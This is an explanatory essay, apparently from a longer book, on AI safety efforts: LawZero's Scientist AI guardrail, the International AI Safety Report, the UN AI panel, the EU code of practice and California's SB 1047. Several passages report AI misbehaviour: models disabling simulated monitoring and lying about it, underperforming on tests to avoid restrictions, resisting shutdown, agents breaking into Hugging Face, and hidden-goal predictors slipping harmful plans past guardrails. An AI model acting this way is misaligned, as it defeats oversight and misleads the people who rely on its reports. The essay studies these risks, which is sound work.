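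In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues build this distinction into the training data. The data would present direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts. Almost everything else would be recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, the system would learn that a claim about gravity appeared on the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025, and would have to work out whether the claim was true. Wildberger's description of Scientist AI as working "purely on the basis of facts" is therefore a little misleading, since most of the facts would be about who said what.

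Scientist AI would also answer each question with no memory of earlier ones, and it would always give the same answer to the same question. This is a safety measure, because a system that remembers its situation can pursue a plan over many conversations.

A system like this could still help with research. Suppose one theory predicts that a drug will shrink nine tumours in ten, and another predicts one in ten. Testing the drug would tell the theories apart. Scientist AI could look for experiments like this, where the leading theories predict different results, and leave people to carry them out. The authors also hope that scientists could use it to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

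### Blocking an agent's action

LawZero's most immediate use for Scientist AI is as a guardrail for other companies' agents. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action would cause a particular kind of harm, and blocks it if the estimate is above a threshold. An instruction such as "do no harm" can mean several things, so Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to consider every plausible reading and estimate the chance that the action violates at least one of them.

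Suppose a power company lets an agent run its computers and caps the acceptable risk of a blackout at 1 in 10,000. The agent proposes three actions.

| Proposed action | Estimated chance of a blackout | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a billing server | 1 in 1,000,000 | Allow |
| Update the software at one substation | 1 in 20,000 | Allow |
| Switch off an alarm that keeps interrupting the work | 1 in 500 | Block |

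The limit applies to one action at a time, so small risks add up. A million permitted actions, each with a risk at the limit of 1 in 10,000, would cause about 100 blackouts. If their average risk were 1 in a million, the company should expect one blackout, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%, assuming the risks are independent. To keep that chance below 1%, the average risk would have to be about 1 in 100 million. A power company might tolerate an occasional blackout, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 is far too high for a harm that nobody recovers from.

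These figures also assume that the estimates are well calibrated, meaning events with an estimated 1% probability happen about 1% of the time. If the guardrail underestimates every risk by a factor of ten, the true risk of the substation update is 1 in 2,000, which is five times the limit, and the update still goes ahead. The million actions with an estimated average risk of 1 in a million would cause about ten blackouts instead of one.

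As with LeCun's guardrails, an agent that searches through many plans is likely to find some that the guardrail misjudges. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. They also propose that it reject requests that rest on extremely improbable assumptions, because probability estimates are least reliable for those.

Another defence is to give more weight to the more worrying theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee goes by its average estimate, it may approve a dangerous action when the member who is right is in the minority. If it always follows its most worried member, it never underestimates the risk, but a single member with an absurd theory can block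 everything.

They compromise by multiplying each theory's plausibility by the risk it predicts, then using the risk estimate from the theory with the highest result. Suppose a theory with 95% plausibility predicts a 1 in 100,000 risk of a blackout, and one with 5% plausibility predicts a risk of 1 in 1,000. The weighted average is about 6 in 100,000, which is under the power company's limit. But the second theory has the higher product, 0.00005 against about 0.00001, so the guardrail uses its estimate of 1 in 1,000 and blocks the action. A theory that predicted the same risk but had a plausibility of one in a million would make no difference.

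With enough independent observations, this cautious estimate is provably at least as high as the true risk, if the true theory is among those the system considers. Weighing up so many theories would take a lot of computing power, and the guardrail would also block some harmless actions.

A fixed limit also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. A patient might have a 40% chance of dying without an operation and a 10% chance with it. A guardrail based only on the 10% risk would block advice to operate. In the 2026 design, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system answers with the probability if it doesn't, so it would allow that advice.

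### What the 2026 proof covers

The 2026 paper mainly addresses the possibility that training accidentally produces a predictor with a hidden goal that gives false estimates to get harmful plans past the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are extremely rare, because helping a complicated plan along requires underestimating the danger many times, in ways that fit together. If a plan needs 20 approvals and random error has a 1 in 10 chance of producing each one, all 20 will occur by chance about once in a hundred billion billion tries.

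Training could still produce a rare predictor if the predictor were rewarded for causing harm or having any other effect on the world. The proposed training excludes such rewards. It would use a fixed set of data, and what happens after people act on an answer would never count for or against the predictor. A predictor trained this way is called "disinterested".

Their main theorem gives an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those that do equally well on the training objective, multiplied by how many times more common training could make them. If the share is one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most a thousand, the chance is at most one in a million.

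The multiplication is correct, but the paper argues that the two numbers are small without having measured either. The first is hard to estimate because a neural network's errors usually aren't independent, although the calculation with 20 approvals treats them as if they were. A network that misjudges one dangerous chemical will probably misjudge similar ones.

The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes either. The badly calibrated guardrail at the power company could cause its ten blackouts without contradicting the paper. The theorem also doesn't cover misuse, deliberately misleading questions or groups of predictors that interact. Even a perfect predictor would miss a hazard if its training data contained too little information about it.

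A predictor might also contain information that doesn't show in its answers. For difficult questions, the 2026 design adds an Explainer, which suggests intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability. If an explanation sounds good but doesn't support its conclusion, the probabilities will be inconsistent, which training penalises. The authors accept that this only partly solves the problem, because the network could contain information that it can't express in words.

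### Could the predictor become an agent?

The predictor can influence events even if it has no goals, because people will act on its answers. Suppose it predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers withdraw their money. If it had predicted that the bank would survive, the customers might have stayed calm and the bank might have survived. When either prediction would come true, the predictor's choice between them determines what happens to the bank.

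In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the question about an imaginary world in which the answer has no effect. In the 2026 design, a scaffold of ordinary program code around the predictor makes the choice according to rules that people can inspect. This is a reasonable solution if somebody does inspect the rules.

A user can also easily turn a predictor into an agent on purpose by asking what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. The 2025 paper describes this loop and acknowledges that asking for plans could bring back subgoals such as self-preservation.

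LawZero's design would therefore keep goals out of the predictor, but it can't keep them out of everything people build with it. A goal written into a scaffold is easier to read and change than one hidden among billions of weights. But the 2026 guarantees don't cover agents built on the predictor, so anyone who builds one still has to choose a goal that won't go wrong. The authors suggest that a second copy of Scientist AI could check the first, and they say technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties.

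### Would anyone use it in time?

Companies may not want a guardrail because it makes an agent less useful whenever it blocks something harmless. If the guardrail has to be as capable as the agent, it could also cost about as much to run. LawZero hopes to find partners, and its vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin that it could work with companies such as Cohere to build its methods into their systems. Ramadori says LawZero would still celebrate if other companies' models became so safe that nobody bought its product.

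Customers might insist on a guardrail even if AI companies don't want one. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and that worries about trust have held some businesses back from using it. These pressures give companies a reason to prevent accidents they might have to pay for, but much less reason to prevent human extinction, because no one would survive to sue them. LawZero probably needs governments to require guardrails against extinction, the danger that most worries Bengio.

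The Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to check what agents do, but a weaker reason to build Scientist AI. Breaking into another company's computers is obviously harmful, so a checker made from an existing language model could probably have spotted it. A new kind of predictor like Scientist AI would be more valuable when the harm is hard to see, or when the checker might itself try to deceive people.

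LawZero may also be too late. Bengio's 2023 estimate of when human-level AI would arrive began at 2028, and in 2026 his laboratory was still writing the requirements for its system. Bengio and colleagues answer with "anytime preparedness", under which they would work on quick and slow solutions in parallel so that they always have something to offer. The quick solution is to train an existing language model further to estimate and explain risks. The slow one is to train a full Scientist AI from scratch, which avoids the habits a language model picks up by imitating people.

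The first guardrail, a quick solution, will probably start from an existing language model, unlike the predictor in the 2026 paper. The strongest safety argument therefore wouldn't apply to it, and it would lack much of what is supposed to make Scientist AI trustworthy. It might still be useful, even if imperfect.

The full version has to match the most capable agents in the world to check them. LawZero's government funding, even if all of it arrives, is about a fifth of what LeCun's AMI Labs had raised by March 2026. It's hard to see how LawZero could build such a system alone in a few years. Its best chance may be to show that the method works on a small scale, so that a larger company or a government adopts it.

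### What LawZero has tested so far

LawZero has published far more theory than experiment. The 2026 paper offers proofs and informal arguments, but no results from a trained predictor. It specifies what converting raw text into records of facts and claims has to achieve, but gives no finished algorithm for it. The paper suggests a cheaper first test, which is to retrain an existing language model on data of this kind and see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely than before.

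The 2024 paper on cautious estimates includes an experiment, but only in a simple simulation. LawZero's researchers have also studied today's models. In a paper on LawZero's publications page, they discuss whether a model that noticed dropout, the random switching-off of neurons during training, could tell that it was being trained. That would be useful to know, but it isn't evidence that Scientist AI works.

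Good evidence that LawZero's approach works would show a guardrail's estimates staying calibrated on unfamiliar actions, even while a capable agent tries to get past it. As of November 2026, LawZero doesn't seem to have published any such evidence.

### Safe Superintelligence Inc. and Russell's institutions

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence Inc. a month later, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said a safe superintelligence would be its only product and that it wouldn't let short-term commercial pressure distract it. Investors put in US$1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. In its first year and a half, the company released no product and published almost nothing about its methods. Outsiders had to take its safety claims largely on trust, whereas they can at least check LawZero's proofs for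 mistakes.

The two founders also want to build different kinds of AI. In an interview with Patel in November 2025, Sutskever favoured building an AI that cares about sentient life, which is closer to Hinton's idea of maternal instincts than to Bengio's Scientist AI. A superintelligence that really cared about people could protect them from other AI systems, whereas a predictor can do so only if somebody acts on its warnings. But if training gave the superintelligence a slightly wrong version of caring, it would be the kind of agent Bengio warns about.

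Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in 2016 with a grant of about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. It mainly produces research papers and trains researchers. Michael Cohen of Berkeley co-wrote all three Scientist AI papers from 2024 to 2026.

The centre's best-known idea is that a machine should be unsure what people want and should learn it from them. In "The Off-Switch Game", Russell and three colleagues showed how this could make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a robot calculates a 60% chance that its plan would gain its owner 10 points and a 40% chance that it would lose the owner 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average. If the robot lets the owner decide, and the owner knows whether the plan is good, the plan goes ahead only when it's good and the average rises to 6. The robot therefore has a reason to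 leave the switch alone, unlike an agent designed only to finish its task. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain about what its owner wants, and it weakens if the owner often makes bad decisions.

Russell also leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit that brings together researchers who worry about extinction and those who worry more about present harms such as discrimination. It mainly organises conferences and makes policy proposals. Because it doesn't train models, it needs far less money than a laboratory. Bengio and Hinton both spoke at its first conference, held in Paris in February 2025 just before a summit of governments there.

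Since 2023, Hinton has contributed mainly through talks and interviews. He has no laboratory working on his idea of giving AI maternal instincts, so other people would have to make it testable. But sceptics can't accuse him of warning people about AI to raise money for his own solution, as they can with Bengio.

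## How did Bengio come to lead official scientific assessments of AI?

Bengio leads official assessments of how serious the dangers of AI are, while also raising money for his own answer to them. The British government gave him the first of these jobs in November 2023, when the countries at its AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park agreed to support a scientific report on advanced AI. By then he had a Turing Award, a university post and, since that September, a seat on an advisory board for Britain's AI taskforce. He was also the first person listed as a signatory of the pause letter. The European Commission later appointed him to help draft a safety code for AI companies, and in 2026 he became co-chair of a scientific panel at the United Nations (UN).

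### How the International AI Safety Report works

Britain provides staff for the *International AI Safety Report* as well as political support. Its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, and some of Bengio's colleagues at Mila work on it too.

Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel. The nominees for the first full report included Canada's chief science adviser, an official from the US Department of Commerce and, for Japan, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. Panel members comment on the text but can't veto any of it. A separate group of just over 30 people, mostly from universities and research institutes, writes the report. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to the panel, to a group of senior advisers that includes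 Hinton and Russell, and to companies and civil-society organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept, and Bengio has final responsibility.

The writers don't recommend specific policies. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the choice facing governments as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. The sections on individual risks end with trade-offs of this kind. For example, keeping AI out of power grids would make some accidents less likely but would give up some of its benefits.

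The rule against recommendations is hard to keep completely. The interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio et al., 2024), concludes that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to spend resources on the risks. Few people would object to such mild advice, but whether to take precautions before there is clear evidence is a policy question, and it's the one on which Bengio and Ng disagree.

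The interim edition also has a page headed "Differing views", for panel members who still objected after Bengio and the secretariat had tried to reach agreement. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, had his objections printed. He thought the tone was "excessively negative" and might make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democratic processes and human rights.

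In the full reports, disagreement mostly appears in the text itself, in sentences about what "some experts" and "others" think. These sentences give the range of opinion but not how many experts hold each view. A reader learns that some experts find human extinction plausible and others don't, but not whether the field is split evenly or 19 to 1.

### From the interim report to the second edition

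Seventy-five experts produced the interim report in six months, in time for the Seoul summit of May 2024. Bengio kept company representatives out of it to avoid conflicts of interest, then invited companies to submit evidence for the next edition. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were among the reviewers of both full reports, while OpenAI is listed as a reviewer of only the second.

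The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out in January 2025 with 96 contributors. In a note added at the front, Bengio explained that the writing had ended on 5 December and that OpenAI had since announced results from a new model, o3. On one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had reached a level that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He asked readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the risk assessments were written.

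Bengio's team then added shorter updates between the annual editions. The first, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) series, appeared in October 2025 and covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second followed in November. Transformer reported that the second full report, in February 2026, had over 100 contributors and about 220 pages.

The same 30 countries, along with the European Union (EU) and the UN, nominated advisers for the interim report and the first full report. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, joined for the full report. In 2026 the number of countries fell to 29, according to the abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). China was still among them, but the United States was not, and Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the report.

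The American absence probably made little difference to the report's text. The US government's adviser was only one of 33, and American academics still helped write the report and the leading American companies still reviewed it. The absence matters more for how the findings are used, because most of the companies that governments would need to regulate are in the United States. But nominating an adviser never committed a government to agreeing with the report, so the 29 governments that stayed haven't endorsed its conclusions either.

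### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The two full reports are similar enough to compare on four subjects.

| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Current AI can't cause it; modest progress in the abilities it would require | Current AI still can't cause it; in laboratory tests, models have disabled simulated oversight and made false statements about it |
| Biological misuse | One company raised its rating of the risk from its best model from "low" to "medium" | Several companies added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make weapons |
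| Cyberattacks | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity; state-backed hackers are exploring it | Criminals and state-backed hackers actively use it; nobody has reported an attack run by AI from start to finish |
| Testing before release | Capabilities are difficult to estimate reliably | Harder than before, because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them |

According to the 2026 report, humans could lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine their control, a tendency to use that ability, and a position from which it could do damage, such as access to a cloud-computing network. The report cites early signs of the ability to undermine control in laboratory tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false answers about what they had done.

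The second condition doesn't require malice. In the writers' example, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so nothing in the training record would have revealed that the agent had learned to go to that place rather than to get the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

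The evidence on biology grew stronger. One model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments, and one study found that only 3% of 375 specialised AI tools for biology had any safeguards. But governments most need to know how much AI helps a person who actually tries to make a weapon, and that remained unclear. Researchers can't lawfully test that directly, so they compare two groups doing a harmless task of similar difficulty, one with AI and one with only the internet. Earlier such studies found small effects or none. A newer one found substantial help, but the writers want larger studies before they rely on it.

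On cyberattacks, the change was from evidence that AI could help attackers to evidence that they were using it. At the end of 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in, leaving people to make only the critical decisions. The writers still don't claim that AI has made cyberattacks more frequent overall, because a rise in recorded attacks could also come from better detection.

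The finding on testing weakens the other three findings. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when they had been told that high scores would lead to restrictions, so a reassuring result isn't always reliable. The statement that current systems can't cause a loss of control rests partly on such results and partly on the observation that agents kept failing at long tasks. Faking those failures would be odd in everyday use, where failure drives away the developer's customers.

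### The UN panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments had agreed to create it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. Its job is to summarize research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects for all member states, without prescribing policy. It covers a wider subject than the safety report, for a much wider audience.

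The UN's secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed the panel's 40 members to the General Assembly in February 2026. They serve three-year terms and come from all five of the UN's regions. They include a research director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft, according to a report by the news agency AFP carried by SpaceDaily. The members then chose Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as their first co-chairs, according to Citizen Portal's *UN scientific AI panel names Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio as co‑chairs* (2026), a machine-written summary of a UN briefing. If the summary is right, fellow experts gave Bengio this post, whereas a government picked him for the safety report.

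The panel has published one document so far, a preliminary report dated 1 July 2026. It came out a few days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, to which the UN invited all 193 member states (Brookings, 2026). Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* gives the report's length as 59 pages and emphasizes the finding that poorer countries will miss out on AI's benefits unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills. The Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw led with the findings that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down and that there is no scientific guarantee AI will remain under human control.

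The absence of a guarantee is a weak finding. A reader could easily take the panel's sentence to mean that loss of control is likely, but that doesn't follow. Science can't guarantee that a new vaccine will never harm anyone either. Regulators approve vaccines because they have good estimates of how rarely harm occurs, whereas nobody has a comparable estimate for AI.

The General Assembly can question the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year, so the panel has a regular audience of governments, which the safety report lacks.

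### Writing rules for the European Union

Bengio's work for the EU was different because he helped to write rules. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose models could cause harm on a large scale, which it calls systemic risk. The Act states those duties in general terms, and a code of practice explains how to fulfil them. The European Commission appointed independent experts to draft the code's safety chapter, and Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures to reduce risk. More than 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and other participants commented on the chapter. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) was published in July 2025.

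Under the chapter, a company first writes down how it will judge and manage the risks of its models. For each new model, it has to consider at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It tests the model, in many cases lets outside evaluators test it too, and compares the results with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is above the limit, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. It also has to protect the weights from theft, send the EU's AI Office a report on the model, and tell the office about serious incidents.

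This is close to the "if-then" scheme that Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors proposed in 2023, and it has the same weakness. The company chooses the limits, so it can set loose ones, follow the code and still release a risky model unless the AI Office objects.

The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. The European Commission points out that the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from those companies, and thinks it may influence practice elsewhere.

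Work on the code overlapped with work on the first safety report, and some of the same people were involved in both. Daniel Privitera was the report's lead writer and Bengio's deputy on the code. Marietje Schaake, a senior adviser on the report, chaired another of the code's working groups. This overlap isn't improper, since few people know both the science and the law. But it means the report's rule against policy recommendations separated the science from policymaking less than it seems to, because some of its contributors were also writing policy for the code.

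### An IPCC for AI?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, is the obvious model for such reports. Like the safety report's authors, the IPCC's authors review existing studies instead of doing new ones and avoid telling governments what to do. The biggest difference is that government delegates must agree to every line of the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. The safety report has no such step. Bengio writes in his foreword that Britain's agreement to give the scientists complete independence was important to him.

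Line-by-line approval lets governments soften findings they dislike. In 2014, for example, delegates removed figures grouping emissions by countries' income from an IPCC summary. But approval also makes findings harder to disown, because a government can't easily dispute a sentence its own delegates accepted. If the 2026 safety report had followed the IPCC's procedure, an unwilling United States could have held it up or bargained over its wording. Bengio's procedure only let it stay away, and the report came out on time without committing the US government to anything.

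The other reason for doing without approval is speed. IPCC assessments take five to seven years. The IPCC's report on the physical science of climate change, published in August 2021, covered papers accepted by the end of that January, so its newest evidence was about six months old, compared with about two months for the 2026 safety report.

AI capabilities can change noticeably even in two months. At the seven-month doubling rate that Bengio cited in his TED talk, and that the 2026 report also uses, agents can handle tasks about 1.2 times as long after two months and 1.8 times as long after six. Governments also keep using a report until the next one appears, when its evidence is about 14 months old and, at the same rate, agents can handle tasks four times as long.

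The 2026 report is already out of date in one important respect. It said that no AI system had been reported to carry out a complete cyberattack, and that long autonomous operations were beyond current agents. Five months after publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. More frequent updates would help, but a team that publishes every month would have little time for review, which is its main advantage over a newspaper.

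IPCC authors also use fixed terms for probability, such as "likely" for a chance of at least 66%. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of measurements. The safety report's section on loss of control contains no probability estimate and, as with Hinton's odds, there are no past cases from which to calculate one.

### Should an advocate chair a neutral assessment?

The case against Bengio as chair is that a chair helps to decide which risks get a section, who writes it and how alarming the summary sounds, and Bengio openly holds strong views on all three. It doesn't depend on his having distorted any finding. He signed the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025, the same month in which his team published its first update. In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC and warned that its leaders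 could only hurt its credibility by straying into advocacy, a standard Bengio clearly doesn't meet.

He deals with the problem partly by saying which role he is speaking in. When Transformer interviewed him about the 2026 report, he switched from chair to researcher before arguing that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest. He switched again to say that he didn't know whether anyone would solve AI alignment in time. But he was still speaking as chair when he said earlier that safety measures were falling behind and that this "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Most people who hear him on the news won't notice the switch and probably wouldn't care about it.

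The report's disclaimers don't help much either. The 2025 edition states that the report "does not represent the views of the Chair" and, two sentences later, that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The 2026 edition changed the wording to "does not necessarily represent", which is more plausible.

The other contributors are a better safeguard. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser on every edition, and Sayash Kapoor, who worked on both full reports, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive slowly. Meta, where LeCun's view of the risks was common at the time, reviewed both full reports. However, LeCun, Ng and Sutton aren't listed as contributors to any edition, though the lists don't show who turned down an invitation. The writers also put an asterisk beside every source that comes mainly from an AI company, but they don't mark sources from organisations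 that campaign about AI risk or raise money to reduce it, which would include LawZero.

The 2026 edition gives LawZero's approach two sentences in a list of research on loss of control. It describes AI systems of this kind as "trustworthy by design", which is the aim of the research and not yet a result. It gives similar space to several competing ideas and describes alignment in general as unsolved. This coverage does little to promote Bengio's laboratory.

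The report is also less alarmed than Bengio, its chair. It says that current AI doesn't pose an immediate risk of loss of control, and it includes the view that AI never will. Events overtook the section on cyberattacks because the writers had underestimated what AI agents could do, whereas an alarmist would be expected to overestimate it. That is only one case, and nobody can yet check the sections on more distant dangers against events.

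Bengio's influence is most likely to show in the choice of subjects. The 2026 report covers only "emerging risks" from the most capable AI, and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which all had sections in the 2025 report. Seoighe had asked for something closer to the opposite. Bengio says that the decision followed long consultation, that uncertainty is greatest about emerging risks, and that the UN panel would cover the broader ones. These reasons are sensible, but the result is an official report devoted largely to the risks that worry its chair most, and he now co-chairs the UN panel that is supposed to balance it.

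His position has since become more awkward. Canada and Germany each nominate an adviser to the safety report, and in September 2026 they promised LawZero up to CAN$300 million. The promise came too late to affect the February edition, but it would pose a conflict of interest for the next one. Bengio openly lists LawZero beside his name in both the safety report and the UN's list of members.

Replacing Bengio with someone who has no opinion would be difficult, because an expert who has studied the subject for years without reaching a view would be a strange choice. LeCun would present the same problem, since he holds the opposite view. A more practical remedy would be to appoint a second chair who disagrees with the first and has to sign the same text. The UN panel has two chairs, but both have supported the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which Ressa announced and Bengio signed.

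## What happened when pioneers took opposite sides on a California law?

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported and Li, Ng and LeCun opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, asked Li to help lead a study of the subject, and signed a weaker law a year later. SB 1047 is the closest thing there is to a test of the pioneers' influence, because they argued publicly about a single bill that Newsom alone then had to sign or veto. It's a rough test, since AI companies, investors and leading Democrats were also pressing him.

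### What SB 1047 would have required

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the one-sentence statement on extinction. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. The smallest data centre that the bill counted as a "computing cluster", one that performs 10²⁰ calculations a second, would need at least eleven and a half days to do that many. A model had to exceed both limits, so if the price of computing halved, a training run that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million and no longer be covered.

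The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. They also included damage on that scale by an AI system acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

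Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety plan that explained how it would test for critical harms. Before release, it would have had to run the tests and take reasonable care to add safeguards, and it couldn't have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, including cases in which a model's unrequested behaviour made a critical harm more likely, which is close to what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face two years later.

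California's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules, and could have sought a court order before anyone was hurt. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the computing cost of training the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model with a computing cost of $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million, then $30 million. If someone used a model to cause a disaster, the developer's liability would have depended on whether it had taken reasonable care, and a court could have considered how its safety plan compared with those of similar companies.

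Wiener amended the bill repeatedly, and the first version was stricter. According to Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that version relied on a "positive safety determination", a reasonable belief that a model had no hazardous capability and wasn't close to having one. Ng (2024), in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, objected to a later draft that made a false certificate perjury, with a possible prison sentence. He also warned that a new five-person regulator could raise fees, move the thresholds and become an easy target for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the firms it is meant to restrain. The final version had no criminal penalties and a nine-member board, and the minimum costs of $100 million for training and $10 million for retraining an existing model stayed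 fixed except for inflation adjustments.

### The argument over open-weight models

Hinton, Bengio and Russell argued that the bill required very little. On 7 August, they and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the legislature's leaders, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). Companies wouldn't need a licence or anyone's permission to train or release a model, and they would assess the risks themselves. The three computer scientists had asked for much more in their 2023 policy paper, including licensing. In the letter, the four also predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look like a mistake within a year.

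Hinton described the bill rather differently in his own statement, which Senator Scott Wiener's office reprinted in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. He wanted "legislation with real teeth". The two descriptions are compatible, since a short list of duties can still carry serious penalties, but they were clearly meant for different audiences.

The opponents worried mainly about the bill's effect on open-weight models. Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody else might delete. LeCun had already written in July that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). He said that "Meta will be fine" but that start-ups would "just die" without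 large models they could download (quoted in The Nation, 2024).

Li was wrong about the kill switch, at least as the bill stood by mid-August. Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that developers had to be able to shut down only the models they controlled, and the final text has the same limit. A developer would have no duty to shut down a copy that someone else had downloaded.

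The rules on releasing models gave LeCun and Ng a better argument. Suppose a company spends $150 million on a model and publishes the weights, and a stranger then spends a few thousand dollars removing the safeguards. Before publishing, the company would have had to test what such changes might do, and it couldn't have published the weights if the changes created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that kept its weights private would have passed the same test more easily, because it would have retained more control. The original developer's duties would have passed to someone else only if that person spent more than $10 million on retraining and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations.

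Ng complained that the bill was hard to follow, and he was right about that. Read literally, its list of "derivatives" leaves out any copy that cost less than $10 million to retrain, which means nearly all of them, yet the duty to test for later modifications plainly covers such copies. Ng also feared that a jury might decide years later that precautions which had seemed reasonable weren't. The final version gave the court some factors to weigh, but judges and juries would still have had to decide what "reasonable care" meant.

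Bengio accepted that the bill would burden open-weight developers. He wrote that for open models much more advanced than existing ones, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise", and that a democratic process should decide how much risk was acceptable. Both sides therefore expected the bill to make it harder to publish the most powerful models, which Bengio thought was one of its merits.

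Li's other main concern was research. She acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but warned that universities would cross it if governments funded them properly. A university that could spend $100 million on one training run could probably afford to test the model. The more serious risk was that companies might have stopped giving away the models that students and academics study.

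Bengio's argument also had a weakness. He wrote that society can't let corporations "grade their own homework", yet he praised the bill for relying on companies' assessments of their own risks. The annual audit would have checked whether a company was following the law, which partly resolves this, but the company would still have designed the tests.

### Interests on both sides

In a note added to Bengio's article, Fortune said that Wiener's office had "facilitated" it. Time listed Ng's business roles, including his investment firm, under his article against the bill. Li's article in Fortune had no comparable note. In *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, which is highly critical of the industry, Lovely points out that Li had founded a billion-dollar start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that fought the bill. LeCun worked for Meta, which released open-weight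 models. Among the supporters, Dan Hendrycks ran the Center for AI Safety and advised Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Fortune (2024). Musk also backed the bill. Hinton no longer worked for an AI company.

None of this shows that anyone was insincere, but readers of Fortune could take only Bengio's connection into account, not Li's.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic opposed it at first, then decided after the amendments that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", according to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*. OpenAI sold the best-known closed models, so its opposition is hard to reconcile with Ng's charge that such companies want regulation to hold back free competitors. Anthropic's position fits the charge a little better, but Anthropic viewed the bill favorably only after the amendments made it milder.

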